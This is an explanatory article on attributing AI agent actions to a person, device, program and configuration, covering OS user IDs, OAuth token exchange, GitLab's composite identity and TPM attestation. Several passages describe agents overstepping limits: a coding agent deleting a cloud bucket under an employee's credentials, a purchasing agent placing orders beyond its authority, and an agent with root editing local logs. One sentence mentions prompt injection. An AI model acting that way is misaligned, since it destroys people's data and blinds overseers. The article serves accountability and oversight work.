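# Composite identity for AI agent sessions: attributing an agent's actions to a person, device, program and configuration

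## What must be known to say who acted when an AI agent acts?

Composite identity records who and what was behind an AI agent's actions on a computer. It combines five facts about one run of the agent in a single record that another party can check: the local account the agent ran under, the person's entry in the organisation's directory, the physical device, the program, and the configuration in force at the time. This record supplies information that ordinary logs often lack. Many agents run on an employee's own machine with the employee's account and credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to services), so the logs usually contain the employee's name and nothing about the agent.

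Suppose a coding agent on an employee's laptop deletes a cloud storage bucket (a named container for files at a cloud provider) one night, and the provider's log records the deletion under the employee's name. An investigator cannot tell from that entry what happened, because the same name would appear in several different cases. The employee may have typed the command, asked the agent to delete that bucket, or asked it to tidy up old test data and gone to bed. Another program on the laptop may have sent the request, or a thief may have sent it from another country with a copy of the employee's credential.

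Cloud logs often also record details such as a network address and a short description of the client software, but these are of limited help. A whole company can share one address, and the client software supplies its own description, so another program can give the same one.

### How an agent comes to act under a person's name

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes AI agents as systems that can make decisions autonomously and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. Current coding agents are built around a language model, which only produces output such as text. The program around the model, called the harness, sends it the conversation so far, reads its output, starts tools and holds the settings.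 In a tool call, the model's output contains a request to use a tool, for instance to edit a file or run a shell command, and the harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model. Some tools are built into the harness. Others come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting agents to outside services. An MCP server may run on the same laptop as the harness or on another company's machine, and it may hold its own credentials.

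An agent session is one continuous run of an agent, from launch to exit, including the subprocesses and tool calls it starts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar idea, the "agent instance", and compares it to a running program with its own process ID. The paper distinguishes instances from the model because two instances of one model can have different users and behave differently, and so may deserve different treatment.

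With these terms the deletion of the bucket goes as follows:

1. The model's output contains a shell command that deletes the bucket.
2. The harness starts a shell to run the command. The operating system runs the shell under the same OS user (local account) as the harness, which is the employee's.
3. The cloud provider's command-line program reads a credential that the employee saved on the laptop at the last sign-in. Any process of that OS user can normally read the file.
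4. The command-line program sends the request with the credential. The provider finds that the credential is valid and that the employee may delete buckets, deletes the bucket, and logs the employee's name.

Every component has worked as its makers intended. Step 4 would look the same if the employee had typed the command in step 1. Sullivan's *What is composite identity for agents?*, a page from the agent-security vendor Speakeasy, makes the same point about single sign-on: a valid sign-in proves that a person authenticated but doesn't show which software is now acting. A program can also get the credential without reading the saved file. 1Password, which sells password managers, warns that other processes run by the same user can read tokens and keys from a local program's memory. So programs that the employee never gave a credential to could also have deleted the bucket.

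### NIST's August 2026 post

In *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post of 27 August 2026, Fisher (2026) treats giving credentials to agents as an old mistake in a new setting. The post draws on public comments on the concept paper and on talks with companies in the field. Security staff have told people for decades not to share passwords, because an organisation can hold someone accountable only if it can verify who attempted a transaction. According to *Back to the Future*, people now commonly give agents their personal and work credentials anyway, though the post provides no figures.

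It objects more specifically to running agents under local user accounts, because such an agent can impersonate the user and has the user's broad access. Commands that an agent runs with the user's authorisation undermine non-repudiation, and the organisation bears the consequences if the agent does something the user did not fully understand or consent to. Local agents are also hard to list in a central register, and they lead people to leave long-lived credentials in files.

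Non-repudiation is protection against someone who falsely denies having done something. NIST's glossary defines it in several ways, some of which involve digital signatures and say that a third party should be able to determine whether a given entity really signed a message. The corresponding security control, as the security company Tenable reproduces it in an audit file for Apple computers, extends to a "process acting on behalf of an individual", which includes an agent. But evidence showing only that either the employee or the employee's agent deleted the bucket is poor protection against denial, because a guilty employee can blame the agent and an innocent one cannot show that the agent did it.

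NIST recommends that organisations give agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, and bind these to the identity of the user or system that operates the agent. Some services have begun to distinguish agents from their users. *Agent identity*, from the data company Snowflake, describes a feature that detects when an agent is active in a session, so that customers can ask both who authorised the access and which agent carried it out. NIST expects agents to keep running on laptops because many developers prefer to work locally. For these agents, the post advises a hardened harness or a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the agent can reach.

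A person's approval is weak evidence that they meant an action to happen if they clicked "allow" without reading the request. People do this when they get too many requests, so NIST is wary of relying on a person to approve each action.

### Terms and tools

This subject uses five terms that are easy to confuse. Identification is picking out a particular person, device or program, as a user name picks out an account. Authentication is checking proof that a party is who or what it claims to be. Authorisation is deciding what that party may do. Attestation is signed evidence about a device or program, which a verifier checks against expected values. Attribution is establishing, usually afterwards, which person, program and device an action came from. In the bucket case, the provider authenticated the credential and authorised the deletion correctly, but attribution still failed.

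Authentication does not carry over easily from people to agents. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that a person can prove identity with something they are, have or know, and that behind all three is one body that persists and resists cloning. Software has no equivalent. Anyone can copy it, and its behaviour does not reliably identify it because the same prompt may lead a model to different actions on different occasions. An agent's description of itself is also weak evidence, since *AI Identity* notes that an operator can publish any "Agent Card" (a public statement of what an agent can do and who runs it) without a third party confirming its contents.

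Attestation is the usual proposal for filling this gap. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes an attestation report as a statement that binds a measurement of the running software to a particular platform and is signed with a key that cannot leave the hardware. The recipient can check what is running, and where, without trusting the software above the hardware. Cloud platforms can offer this for a whole workload. Laptops are harder mainly because, as 1Password points out, a typical laptop does not by default offer hardware-backed proof of which process is asking for access.

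These proofs rest on a few pieces of cryptography:

- A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from data of any length. A change to a single byte of a program almost certainly gives a different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct two programs with the same one. A measurement is a hash that someone records in order to compare it later.
- A key pair consists of a private key, which its holder keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The holder uses the private key to compute a digital signature over a message. With the public key, anyone can check that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has altered the message since.
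- A bearer token is a piece of data that gives access to whoever presents it, much as a cloakroom ticket does.

The bucket credential may well be a bearer token. According to the NIST post, bearer tokens and static API keys (fixed secret strings that programs send to a service) "do not prove identity". NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens on 15 September, a few weeks after the post. A service can reduce the danger from a stolen token by requiring a fresh signature with it, so that a thief also needs the private key. If that key is in the laptop's security hardware, the thief cannot copy it to another machine. This protects against the thief abroad but does little to distinguish the agent from the employee, since both may be able to use the key on the same laptop.

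### The five parts

Composite identity adds the facts that the credential leaves out.

| Part | Question it answers | Who or what vouches for it | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS user | Which local account did the agent's processes run under? | The operating system | The link between the processes and an account, and with it the files and credentials they could reach |
| Enterprise identity | Which person in the organisation's directory signed in? | The identity provider (the organisation's sign-in service), through a signed token | A name with meaning outside the laptop, where the local account may just be "admin" |
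| Device | Which physical machine did the session run on? | The machine's security hardware, through a signature with its device key | The difference between the employee's laptop and a stranger's computer with a stolen token |
| Program | Which program ran, and who built it? | The publisher, through a signature on the program, and the software that measured the copy on the laptop | The difference between the agent, a script, malware and a person at the keyboard |
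| Active configuration | Which settings, instructions, permissions, tools and model were in force? | The harness, or better a separate program that measures what the harness loaded | The difference between the agent as the company approved it and the same agent with its safeguards off |

The evidence for some rows is stronger than for others. A signature from security hardware is hard to forge, even for someone who controls the laptop's software. A harness's report of its own settings is much weaker evidence, because an attacker who has altered the harness can make it report whatever the company expects.

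No single row identifies what deleted the bucket. The OS user matches every process that ran under the employee's account that night, including the agent, the browser, a backup script, any malware, and the shell the employee types into. The enterprise identity matches all of these, plus the employee's processes on any other machine where they had signed in. The device matches every account and every program on it. If 3,000 employees have the same release of the agent, the program's hash is identical on all 3,000 laptops. If the company also distributes one set of settings, the configuration measurement may be identical too.

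Combinations of these facts work better, but some obvious ones are still not enough. The person, OS user and device together do not show whether the employee or the agent acted. The program's identity can, if there is evidence that the program started the deletion and was not merely open at the time. The configuration is more relevant to responsibility, which depends partly on whether the agent had to ask before deleting anything and whether the employee or the company had switched that requirement off. Two sessions that the employee starts side by side with the same settings share all five facts, so a record also needs a session identifier. Even then, the instruction may have come from a stranger who planted text in a file that the model read (prompt injection).

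The facts must also all describe the same session. A sign-in log from the morning, a device inventory from last week and a program list from last month can all be accurate without describing the session that deleted the bucket.

### Different uses of the term

"Composite identity" has no fixed meaning. The software-development platform GitLab introduced its version in January 2025, linking an agent's identity to that of the person who instructs it (GitLab, 2025). GitLab's documentation, *Composite identity*, defines the result as one token for two identities, a human user and a service account (an account that belongs to software).

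Sullivan's version has four parts: the person, the agent, the client (roughly the harness) and the task. It leaves out the device and the configuration. Including the task lets credentials expire when the work is done, which is an advantage for authorisation, and the five-part version has no direct equivalent. In the bucket case, Sullivan's version would show what the session was meant to do, but would not by itself show whether the session ran on the employee's laptop.

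The "five dimensional identity vector" of Ceros, a product that the security company Beyond Identity launched in June 2026, is the closest match to the five facts in the table. The company's announcement, published by CIO Influence as *Ceros Launches Providing Unified Identity, Observability and Governance for Every AI Agent*, lists five questions: who is running the agent, how that user was authenticated and authorised, whether the device complies with company policy, which applications, tools or skills the agent is running, and which configuration it launched with. The list differs slightly from the table because two of its questions concern the user and its device question covers compliance rather than which machine is in use. The configuration can also change after launch.

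Ceros, which works with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, gives some idea of what such a record contains. According to The Hacker News (2026), before the model produces any output, Ceros collects the state of the device in under 250 milliseconds, along with the hash of every program in the chain that launched the agent. It then ties the session to a verified person and signs with a key bound to the hardware. Beyond Identity's *Your first 5 minutes with Ceros* gives an example chain that runs from the login program through the shell, the Node.js runtime and Ceros's own wrapper to the agent. The commercial case for such records is that they help trace an action to the agent that took it. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond Identity launches Ceros AI agent security platform* (2026) notes that a large company can have hundreds of automated AI workflows, and that finding the one agent behind a suspicious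 file change is often difficult.

Other writers use "composite" for different things. For NHIMG, a publisher on non-human identities, it can mean managing an agent's tokens, service account and permissions as one unit. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses "composite principal" for the whole chain through which authority reached the agent. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) uses "composite attestation" for binding evidence about the hardware to a signed record of an action. Unlike the five facts, which start from the session, that proposal starts from a single action.

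Standards bodies are still deciding which facts an agent's identity should include. In its February 2026 concept paper, NIST asked whether to tie that identity to specific hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how to enforce this. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In November, *Agent Authenticator* (2026) reviewed enterprise products and reported no known product that uses a single credential to bind an agent's key to both attested hardware and a mandate signed with the person's passkey (a sign-in key).

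Recording more facts also means recording more about the employee. After the November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why people want to identify agents at all, and what this implies for those on whose behalf the agents act. Chan and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that an agent can be linked to a person without making the person's name public. A party can hold the link and disclose it only to someone with the authority to ask, for instance in a legal case.

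## Which person was behind the session?

Two of the five facts, the OS user and the enterprise identity, point to a person. The operating system attaches an OS user to every process, but that account is only meaningful on one machine. The identity provider handles the enterprise identity only when someone signs in or an application requests a token. To find out whose session deleted the bucket, an investigator needs both facts, along with evidence that the OS account on that laptop belonged to the person with that enterprise identity at the time.

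### What the operating system records

Linux identifies each account by a number, its user ID or UID. The first account on a new machine is often 1000, so a company may have thousands of laptops with a user 1000 on each, and the number is useless without the name of the machine. Each process carries several UIDs:

- The real UID is normally the account that started the process.
- The effective UID is the account whose permissions apply when the process tries to do something, such as delete a file.
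- The login UID is the account through which somebody entered the machine. Linux's audit system, which logs security-related events, keeps this number so that a later change of account does not hide where a process came from.

A new process inherits these numbers from the process that starts it. In the bucket case, the harness, the shell and the cloud provider's command-line program therefore all have 1000 in every field, as they would if the employee had typed the command.

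The numbers differ when a program runs with another account's rights. The usual example is `sudo`, which lets a permitted user run a command as the administrator account, root, whose UID is 0. When the employee starts `sudo`, its effective UID is 0 and its real UID is still 1000. After checking that the employee may run the command as root, `sudo` normally sets both numbers to 0 and then runs it. Neither number then identifies the employee, but the login UID is still 1000. A sufficiently privileged process can overwrite the login UID too, unless the administrator has locked it.

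Other systems have near equivalents. macOS attaches an audit user ID to each process, and Windows attaches an access token that contains the account's security identifier and a number that identifies the logon session.

Process ancestry separates a shell that the harness started from one that the employee opened, even though every UID matches. Each process has an ID and a record of its parent's ID, so an investigator can follow the chain from the command-line program to the shell, the harness and the terminal in which the employee launched the harness. But when a parent exits, Linux gives its surviving children a new parent, and it eventually reuses old process IDs. Monitoring software has to record each process as it starts, because nobody can reliably rebuild the chain later. Even a complete chain may not show whether the person or the agent issued a particular command.

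### What the identity provider records

Many identity providers use OpenID Connect, a standard in which the provider gives an application a signed ID token about the person who logged in. The token identifies the provider (`iss`), the application (`aud`) and the person (`sub`, short for subject). The provider never reassigns a subject identifier, so it is better evidence than an email address, which a company may give to someone new after an employee leaves. The token may also contain when the person authenticated (`auth_time`) and the methods they used (`amr`), such as a password or a hardware key. Both are often optional, so a company that wants them in its session records must make sure its provider includes them.

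The authentication time matters because, with single sign-on, a token can be issued hours after the employee last authenticated. An employee might sign in with a fingerprint at 09:00, and the provider then issues tokens to other applications for the rest of the day without asking again. If the session record keeps only the time of issue, a token issued at 17:30 would make it look as if the employee was at the keyboard then, but a program may have fetched it by itself.

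The strength of the evidence also depends on the authentication method. A password shows that someone knew it, while a key that the laptop releases only after a fingerprint shows that someone able to unlock that laptop was there. Neither shows who gave the agent its instructions afterwards.

### Linking the account to the person

Companies mostly have three ways to connect UID 1000 on a given laptop with an entry in the directory.

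The weakest evidence of who was behind a session is the device management record, an inventory of which laptop the company issued to whom. It is easy to get and covers every machine, but it doesn't show who was using the laptop during the session. If the employee lends the laptop to a colleague, or the IT department reissues it but doesn't update the inventory until a week later, the record can name the wrong person.

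Sign-in on the machine gives better evidence. If the login window uses the directory account, the operating system and the identity provider authenticate the same person at the same time, and the company can store the local account with the directory identifier. Windows and macOS both support this, and Linux machines can take their accounts from a directory. Because laptops have to work without a network, the operating system may accept an offline sign-in that the identity provider has no record of.

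A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person or device. Management software can install one on the laptop, and a program there can then use the matching private key to authenticate to a remote service as that person or device. This proves only that something on the laptop could use the key. A certificate may also remain valid for months after the facts in it have changed, unless the company revokes it.

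The harness can avoid some of this guesswork by prompting the employee to sign in when the session starts. The resulting token belongs to that session, so the company doesn't have to infer the person from the account. But if the browser is already signed in, the employee may only have to click once, or do nothing at all.

### When the two disagree

The table gives the UIDs that a Linux machine would typically record for the program that deletes the bucket, depending on how the program was started. The employee's UID is 1000.

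| How the program came to run | Real UID | Effective UID | Login UID |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the employee's terminal, typed or through an agent | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| The same, through `sudo` | 0 | 0 | 1000 |
| By a colleague who logged in remotely to the employee's account | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| In a container that Docker's background service started as root | 0 | 0 | none |
| From the employee's own schedule, at 02:00 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
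| In a service that starts with the machine, under its own account | 990 | 990 | none |

Three different rows have 1000 in every column. The colleague's remote login uses a shared account, and the UIDs cannot distinguish the people who share it. The remote-login service's log normally records which key opened the connection, so it can be used to tell them apart if each person has their own key. Developers also often connect in the other direction, from their laptop to a server where everyone uses one account with a name like "dev". The identity provider then has a record of the sign-in from the laptop, but the agent runs on the server, and only the connection log links the two.

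Any record a laptop keeps about its user is less reliable if that user has administrator rights, as many developers do. An administrator can start a process under another account or edit local log files, and so can an agent that manages to run commands as root. The company can send log entries to another machine as they are written, which protects the entries already sent from later edits on the laptop.

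Processes in a container, a closed-off environment for running programs, do not always inherit the employee's login UID. When the employee or the agent requests a Docker container, a background service that started with the machine starts the container's processes. They therefore have no login UID, and the employee's shell is not among their ancestors. On a Mac, the containers run inside a Linux virtual machine, and the Mac's process records do not cover processes inside it. Some container tools have no background service and start the container directly from the user's shell, which preserves the login UID.

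On common Linux distributions, the scheduler sets a job's login UID to that of the employee who owns the schedule, so a job that runs at 02:00 looks as though the employee had logged in to start it. The identity provider has no record of a sign-in at that hour, and this mismatch suggests that nobody was present.

A session left running overnight produces the same pattern, and so did the one that may have deleted the bucket. Suppose the employee signed in at 09:00, launched the agent at 17:30 and went home, and the deletion happened at 02:14. All the UIDs are correct. The identity provider may also have an entry from 02:10, when a program renewed an expired token with no one there. The session record should list the times of authentication, session start and action separately, because any one of them alone would mislead readers about where the employee was.

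### Putting the person and the agent in one token

So far the facts about the person have stayed on the laptop and at the identity provider. The cloud provider that logged the deletion received only a credential with the employee's name. OAuth, the common standard for giving applications limited access to a service, has an extension that can put two names in one token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines this extension.

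It distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If A impersonates B, A receives B's rights within some limits and is "indistinguishable from B in that context". If B delegates to A, A keeps a separate identity, and everyone can see that A is acting for B. An agent with the employee's saved credential is impersonating the employee. With delegation, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The employee signs in, and the harness obtains a token about the employee. This is the subject token. It may contain a `may_act` entry that names an agent which is allowed to act for the employee.
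2. The agent obtains a token about itself, the actor token.
3. The harness sends both to the company's authorisation server, which issues tokens. It can also state which service the new token is for and which permissions, or scope, it wants.
4. The server checks both tokens and its own policy. It can compare the `may_act` entry with the actor token, and refuse if they name different agents.
5. The server issues a new token, and the agent presents it to the cloud provider.

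The contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://signin.example.com",
  "aud": "https://storage.example.com",
  "sub": "employee@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-7f3a" },
  "scope": "bucket:read",
  "exp": 1796437200
}
```

The outer `sub` identifies the person the request is made for, and `act` identifies the party making it. The token works only at the storage service, permits reading, and expires at 02:20 on 5 December 2026, a time `exp` gives in seconds since 1970. The deletion would have failed with this token. If the scope had allowed deletion, the provider could have logged both names.

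Jones and colleagues call such a token a composite token, but their standard does not guarantee one. The actor token is optional, and without it only impersonation is possible. Even when the harness sends an actor token, the authorisation server decides whether to include both parties. The cloud provider then decides whether to log the `act` entry, and if it logs only `sub`, the log identifies only the employee.

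Narrowing is optional too. The harness may ask for a smaller scope and the server may grant one, but Jones and colleagues only suggest limiting scope and lifetime to protect against abuse. In their example of delegation, the new token has exactly the same scope as the user's original. A careless request can also be very broad, because a token's rights cover every scope it lists at every service it lists, so three scopes at four services make twelve combinations. Revoking the employee's original token does not automatically revoke the new one.

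The presence of `act` does not mean that an AI agent was involved, because the actor in the standard's examples is an administrator or a web service. McGuinness (2026), in the April draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing specifications provide no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types or to classify what kind of entity an actor is. A name like "coding-agent-7f3a" could refer to a product, one installation of it or a single session, and attributing an action requires identifying the session. When one agent hands work to another, one `act` is nested inside the next.

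### How GitLab combines a person and a service account

GitLab's composite identity also puts two parties in one token, but the other way round. The token belongs to a service account, which represents the agent, and the scope identifies the person by user ID, such as `user:123`. According to GitLab's developer documentation, a request succeeds only if both the service account and the person have access to the resource.

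When the person and the agent's service account have different roles, the more restrictive role applies. In GitLab's example, a user with the Maintainer role starts an agent whose service account has the lower Developer role, and the agent works as a Developer. This prevents a person from gaining rights by going through an agent and the agent from using all the rights of a senior person. It does not limit the agent to the project it was started for. If the service account has access to five projects and the person belongs to all of them, an agent that the person started for one can reach the other four.

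Which name appears depends on which record one reads. When a person starts the agent and it works through the service account, GitLab assigns names as follows:

| Record | Name | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Audit event | The service account, "on behalf of" the person | The agent performed the action |
| Merge request (a proposal to add code to a project) | The person | Otherwise the person could approve code that their own agent wrote |
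| Author of a commit (a saved change to the code) that the agent pushes directly | The service account | The agent generated the change |
| Committer of the same commit | The person | An optional setting bars committers from approving the change |

If the merge request named the agent as its author, the employee could ask the agent for code and then approve the result as though a colleague had written it. By default, GitLab stops people from approving their own merge requests, and rules for financial reporting and security certification often require the author and approver to be different people. For compliance purposes, GitLab considers prompting an AI system to write code equivalent to writing it.

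These rules are still changing. Two settings in development would store an agent session's comments under the name of the person who started it. Several features can also share one service account, so the same "user" may appear to have both written and reviewed a merge request. As of May 2026, composite identity did not cover GitLab's agentic chat in the web interface or in code editors, and the code editor version is similar to the laptop agent.

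### Should an agent have its own identity?

In its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online sign-in, recommends above all that agents have distinct identities instead of borrowed credentials. The foundation argues that this matters for more than audit logs, because rate limits, session controls and the detection of unusual behaviour all work on the assumption that one credential belongs to one actor with fairly steady habits. An agent that makes thousands of requests an hour under an employee's name breaks that assumption and makes it harder to notice when a thief has taken over the employee's account.

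According to members of the group behind the response, private equity firms have let AI assistants use partners' credentials to read email and documents during acquisitions, and insurers have AI agents making claim decisions while signed in as human adjusters. These accounts include no names or numbers, so they show that the practice exists but not how common it is.

NIST's August post took the same position, and in it Fisher points to existing standards that companies can use to give agents separate identities. The post promised a sequel on the principles behind durable agent identity, and NIST published the next in the series, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), on 27 October. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that two industry coalitions likewise asked for "clear differentiation between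 human intent and agent execution".

Borrowing the employee's account still has advantages. It works today with every service the employee can use, including those with no support for agents. The agent's access ends when the company closes the employee's account, whereas a separate account may stay open after the person who requested it leaves. Borrowing also keeps responsibility with someone who can answer for the result. A separate identity can accumulate its own permissions, which could let a junior employee use the agent to do things the employee isn't allowed to do. GitLab addresses this by requiring both the employee and the agent to have access.

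Most proposals to give agents a separate identity still keep the person's. The OpenID Foundation wants credentials that verifiably link to both the agent software and the person or organisation it works for, and wants that link in every log entry. The practical disagreement is mostly about effort and which name a given rule should use. Separate names are better for investigation, but rules about approving one's own work still need the person's name.

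On a laptop, however, a separate credential achieves little if the agent still runs under the employee's account. The employee's other programs may also be able to use it, so finding the agent's name on the deletion would not rule out the employee. For local agents, the OpenID Foundation recommends workload identity, which gives a program its own credentials, with short-lived tokens tied to the agent and its task. But something on the laptop must identify which program is the agent before handing over those credentials.

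A separate OS user for the agent helps with this. If the employee launches the harness through `sudo` under an account with UID 1001, the agent's processes have 1001 as their real and effective UIDs and 1000 as their login UID. The operating system then records both the agent and the person, much as a token does with `act` and `sub`. File permissions can also stop the employee's programs from reading the agent's credentials. This setup is somewhat less convenient because the agent needs explicit access to the employee's project files, and an employee with administrator rights can still bypass the separation.

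### Agents with no person present

Some agents start when an email arrives or a timer runs out, so there is no signed-in user whose identity they could borrow. They usually run under an existing service account instead. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that runs a purchasing agent this way. The agent runs unattended with broad permissions, and two weeks later the auditors find orders beyond its authority, contracts awarded without competition and changes to suppliers' bank details. The logs lead to a service account that the company had set up for something else, and no named person is responsible for the agent. Bradshaw's remedy includes making a named person, the sponsor, answerable for the agent and setting explicit limits on what it may do alone.

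The token formats can represent an agent acting on its own behalf. Such an agent is neither delegating nor impersonating, so it can be the `sub` of its own token, with no `act`. Similarly, when no human request triggered a run, GitLab lists the service account as both author and committer of the resulting commits.

When no person started a session, its record should leave the enterprise identity empty and name the sponsor in a separate field. Putting the sponsor in `sub` would be a mistake, because the token would look exactly like one from a session the sponsor had launched, even if they were on holiday at the time. The employee did start the overnight session on the laptop, so their name belongs in `sub` even at 02:14. Jones and colleagues allow for this by letting the server issue a refresh token, which can be used to obtain new access tokens when the user is no longer there.

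## What does hardware attestation prove about the device?

The facts about the person leave open whether the request to delete the bucket came from the employee's laptop or from a thief's computer with a copy of the credential. Evidence from the laptop's security hardware can settle this in some cases. It can support two separate claims, which people often run together:

- This key is in this device's hardware.
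- This device started up with this software.

A laptop can pass a check of its identity and fail a check of its software. If someone installs an altered kernel (the core of the operating system) on the employee's laptop, the security chip still signs with its genuine keys. Conversely, a stranger's laptop can start a standard copy of Windows and pass only the software check.

### Proving that a key is in the hardware

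Most Windows and Linux laptops have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is either a separate security chip or a protected part of the main processor. It creates keys and signs with them, and software on the laptop can ask it to use a key but cannot read the private half. A signature alone doesn't reveal any of this, because a private key in an ordinary file produces signatures that look just the same. TPM key attestation supplies the missing evidence, using three kinds of key:

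- The endorsement key is the TPM's permanent identity. The manufacturer normally issues a certificate for it, which shows that it belongs to a genuine TPM.
- The attestation key signs statements about the TPM's own contents. The TPM refuses to use it on outside data that imitates such a statement, so malware cannot get a forged one signed.
- The device key is the one the laptop later uses to authenticate or to sign a session record.

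A company can enrol a laptop as follows:

1. The TPM creates an attestation key. Management software sends its public half to the company's certificate server, along with the endorsement key's certificate.
2. The server checks the manufacturer's signature on that certificate. It then encrypts a random secret in such a way that only the TPM with that endorsement key can recover it, and only if the same TPM also holds the attestation key.
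3. The laptop returns the secret, so the server knows that both keys are in one genuine TPM.
4. The TPM creates the device key and uses the attestation key to sign a description of it. The description includes the facts that the TPM generated the key itself and will not release it.
5. The server checks the description and issues a certificate for the device key.

At this point the company knows that the key is in a genuine TPM, but not necessarily in which laptop. The endorsement certificate identifies a chip, and the company needs another record to connect that chip with the laptop it issued to the employee. *Device Identity in 2025* (2025), a set of slides from Smallstep, which sells device identity products, describes one way to do this. The laptop ships with a private key already in its TPM, and the matching public key goes into the company's inventory. When the employee unpacks the laptop,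 it enrols with that key.

Macs have no TPM and instead use the Secure Enclave, a separate processor inside Apple's chips that also creates keys and never releases them. During enrolment, the Mac contacts Apple's servers, which issue a certificate containing details such as its serial number and operating system version. The company enrolling the Mac checks this certificate against Apple's root key. It therefore depends on Apple to recognise the individual machine, whereas a TPM manufacturer usually has no further role once the chip leaves the factory.

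Device management software usually starts the enrolment, and how much this proves about the device depends heavily on the method. Some products send the server only a serial number, which Smallstep compares to "a username without a password". Anyone who has seen the label on the laptop can send the same number. An older enrolment protocol, SCEP, commonly relies on a password, so someone who learns the password may be able to get a certificate for a key stored in an ordinary file. Smallstep recommends ACME Device Attestation, in which the server issues a certificate only after checking evidence from the hardware. Smallstep developed it with Google, and Apple supports it under the name Managed Device Attestation. It works on all the main laptop systems, although Smallstep acknowledges some limitations on macOS.

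Requiring a signature from the device key keeps out a thief who has only a copied credential, but not one who has malware on the laptop. The malware can receive requests from the thief's machine, have the laptop's TPM sign them, and send back the signatures. A valid signature therefore proves that the laptop's TPM signed the request, but not that the agent session ran on the laptop.

### How measured boot works

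Evidence for the second claim comes from measured boot, in which each piece of startup software measures the next one before running it. The TPM stores the results in platform configuration registers, or PCRs. Software cannot write a chosen value into a PCR. It can only extend the register with a new measurement *m*:

```
PCR_new = H(PCR_old || m)
```

*H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, and `||` joins two values end to end. The registers used for startup reset to a fixed value, usually zero, when the machine restarts. Until then, nothing can undo an extension.

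Consider a boot chain with three components. The firmware is the first software to run, the boot loader finds and starts the operating system, and the kernel takes over from there. With measurements m1, m2 and m3, the register goes through these values:

```
P1 = H(0  || m1)     firmware
P2 = H(P1 || m2)     boot loader
P3 = H(P2 || m3)     kernel
```

SHA-256 values have 64 hexadecimal digits, so this example uses a simpler toy hash. It joins two two-digit numbers and takes the remainder after division by 97. For instance, joining 41 and 27 gives 4127, which leaves a remainder of 53. The table shows an approved boot and one in which an attacker has changed only the boot loader.

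| Component | Approved: measurement | Approved: register | Changed: measurement | Changed: register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 00 | | 00 |
| Firmware | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Boot loader | 27 | 53 | **85** | 14 |
| Kernel | 68 | **33** | 68 | **13** |

The kernel is identical in both boots, but the final value is 13 instead of 33 because it depends on everything that came before. The value also depends on order, so the approved components in the order firmware, kernel, boot loader would give 18.

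The altered boot loader can't remove its own measurement, because the firmware recorded it before the boot loader ran. But it can report a false measurement for the kernel. With the toy hash, it could report 88, and the register would return to 33. With SHA-256, finding a measurement that does this is infeasible. The boot loader could still report 68 while starting a different kernel, so once one component is bad, the measurements after it can't be trusted. The final value will still be wrong, because it includes the altered boot loader's measurement.

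A final value of 13 shows that something changed but not what, so the machine also keeps an event log, which lists every measurement in order with the component it belongs to. Anyone can repeat the extensions from the log and check whether they produce the value in the register. If they do, the log has the same measurements in the same order as the TPM received them, and it shows that the boot loader's is 85 instead of 27. The machine can store the log in an ordinary file because altering a measurement in it would break the match. Real machines also spread the measurements over several registers, so a company can ignore the registers that change for harmless reasons.

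To convince another machine, the laptop needs the TPM to sign the register values:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. Software on the laptop passes the nonce to the TPM and selects the registers to report.
3. The TPM hashes the values of those registers together, and signs this hash and the nonce with the attestation key. The result is called a quote.
4. The laptop sends the quote and the event log to the verifier.
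5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, repeats the extensions in the log, and compares the measurements with the reference values it expects.

The nonce shows that the TPM signed the quote after the verifier asked for it, but the measurements in the quote date from startup. If the employee switched the laptop on at 08:55 and malware took over the running kernel at noon, a quote at 17:30 would be fresh, correctly signed and contain the same measurements as one from 09:00. The startup measurements also don't cover the harness, which starts long after the kernel and must be measured separately.

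Measured boot records each component but doesn't stop it from running, whereas Secure Boot refuses to start a component without an acceptable signature. The measured boot record is useful only if the verifier has good reference values, which are hard to maintain for laptops. Every firmware or kernel update changes a measurement, and a company with six laptop models has at least six sets of firmware to track. If its reference values are a week out of date, healthy laptops will fail the check.

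### Who checks the evidence

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has a standard vocabulary for this in its Remote Attestation Procedures architecture, RATS for short. RATS separates the party that produces evidence from the party that judges it, and both from the party that acts on the judgement. In the bucket case, the roles might fall as follows:

| RATS role | What it does | In the bucket case |
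|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The laptop, with its TPM |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | The company's attestation service |
| Relying party | Decides what to allow or log, based on the result | The cloud provider, or the company's sign-in service |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware | The TPM manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The laptop maker, the operating system's publisher or the IT department |

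The cloud provider doesn't need to understand TPM quotes. The laptop can send its evidence to the verifier, get back a signed result and show it to the provider, much as a traveller shows a passport. Or the provider can receive the evidence and forward it to the verifier for a background check. The first arrangement is less work for the provider, but the provider has to make sure that the result is recent.

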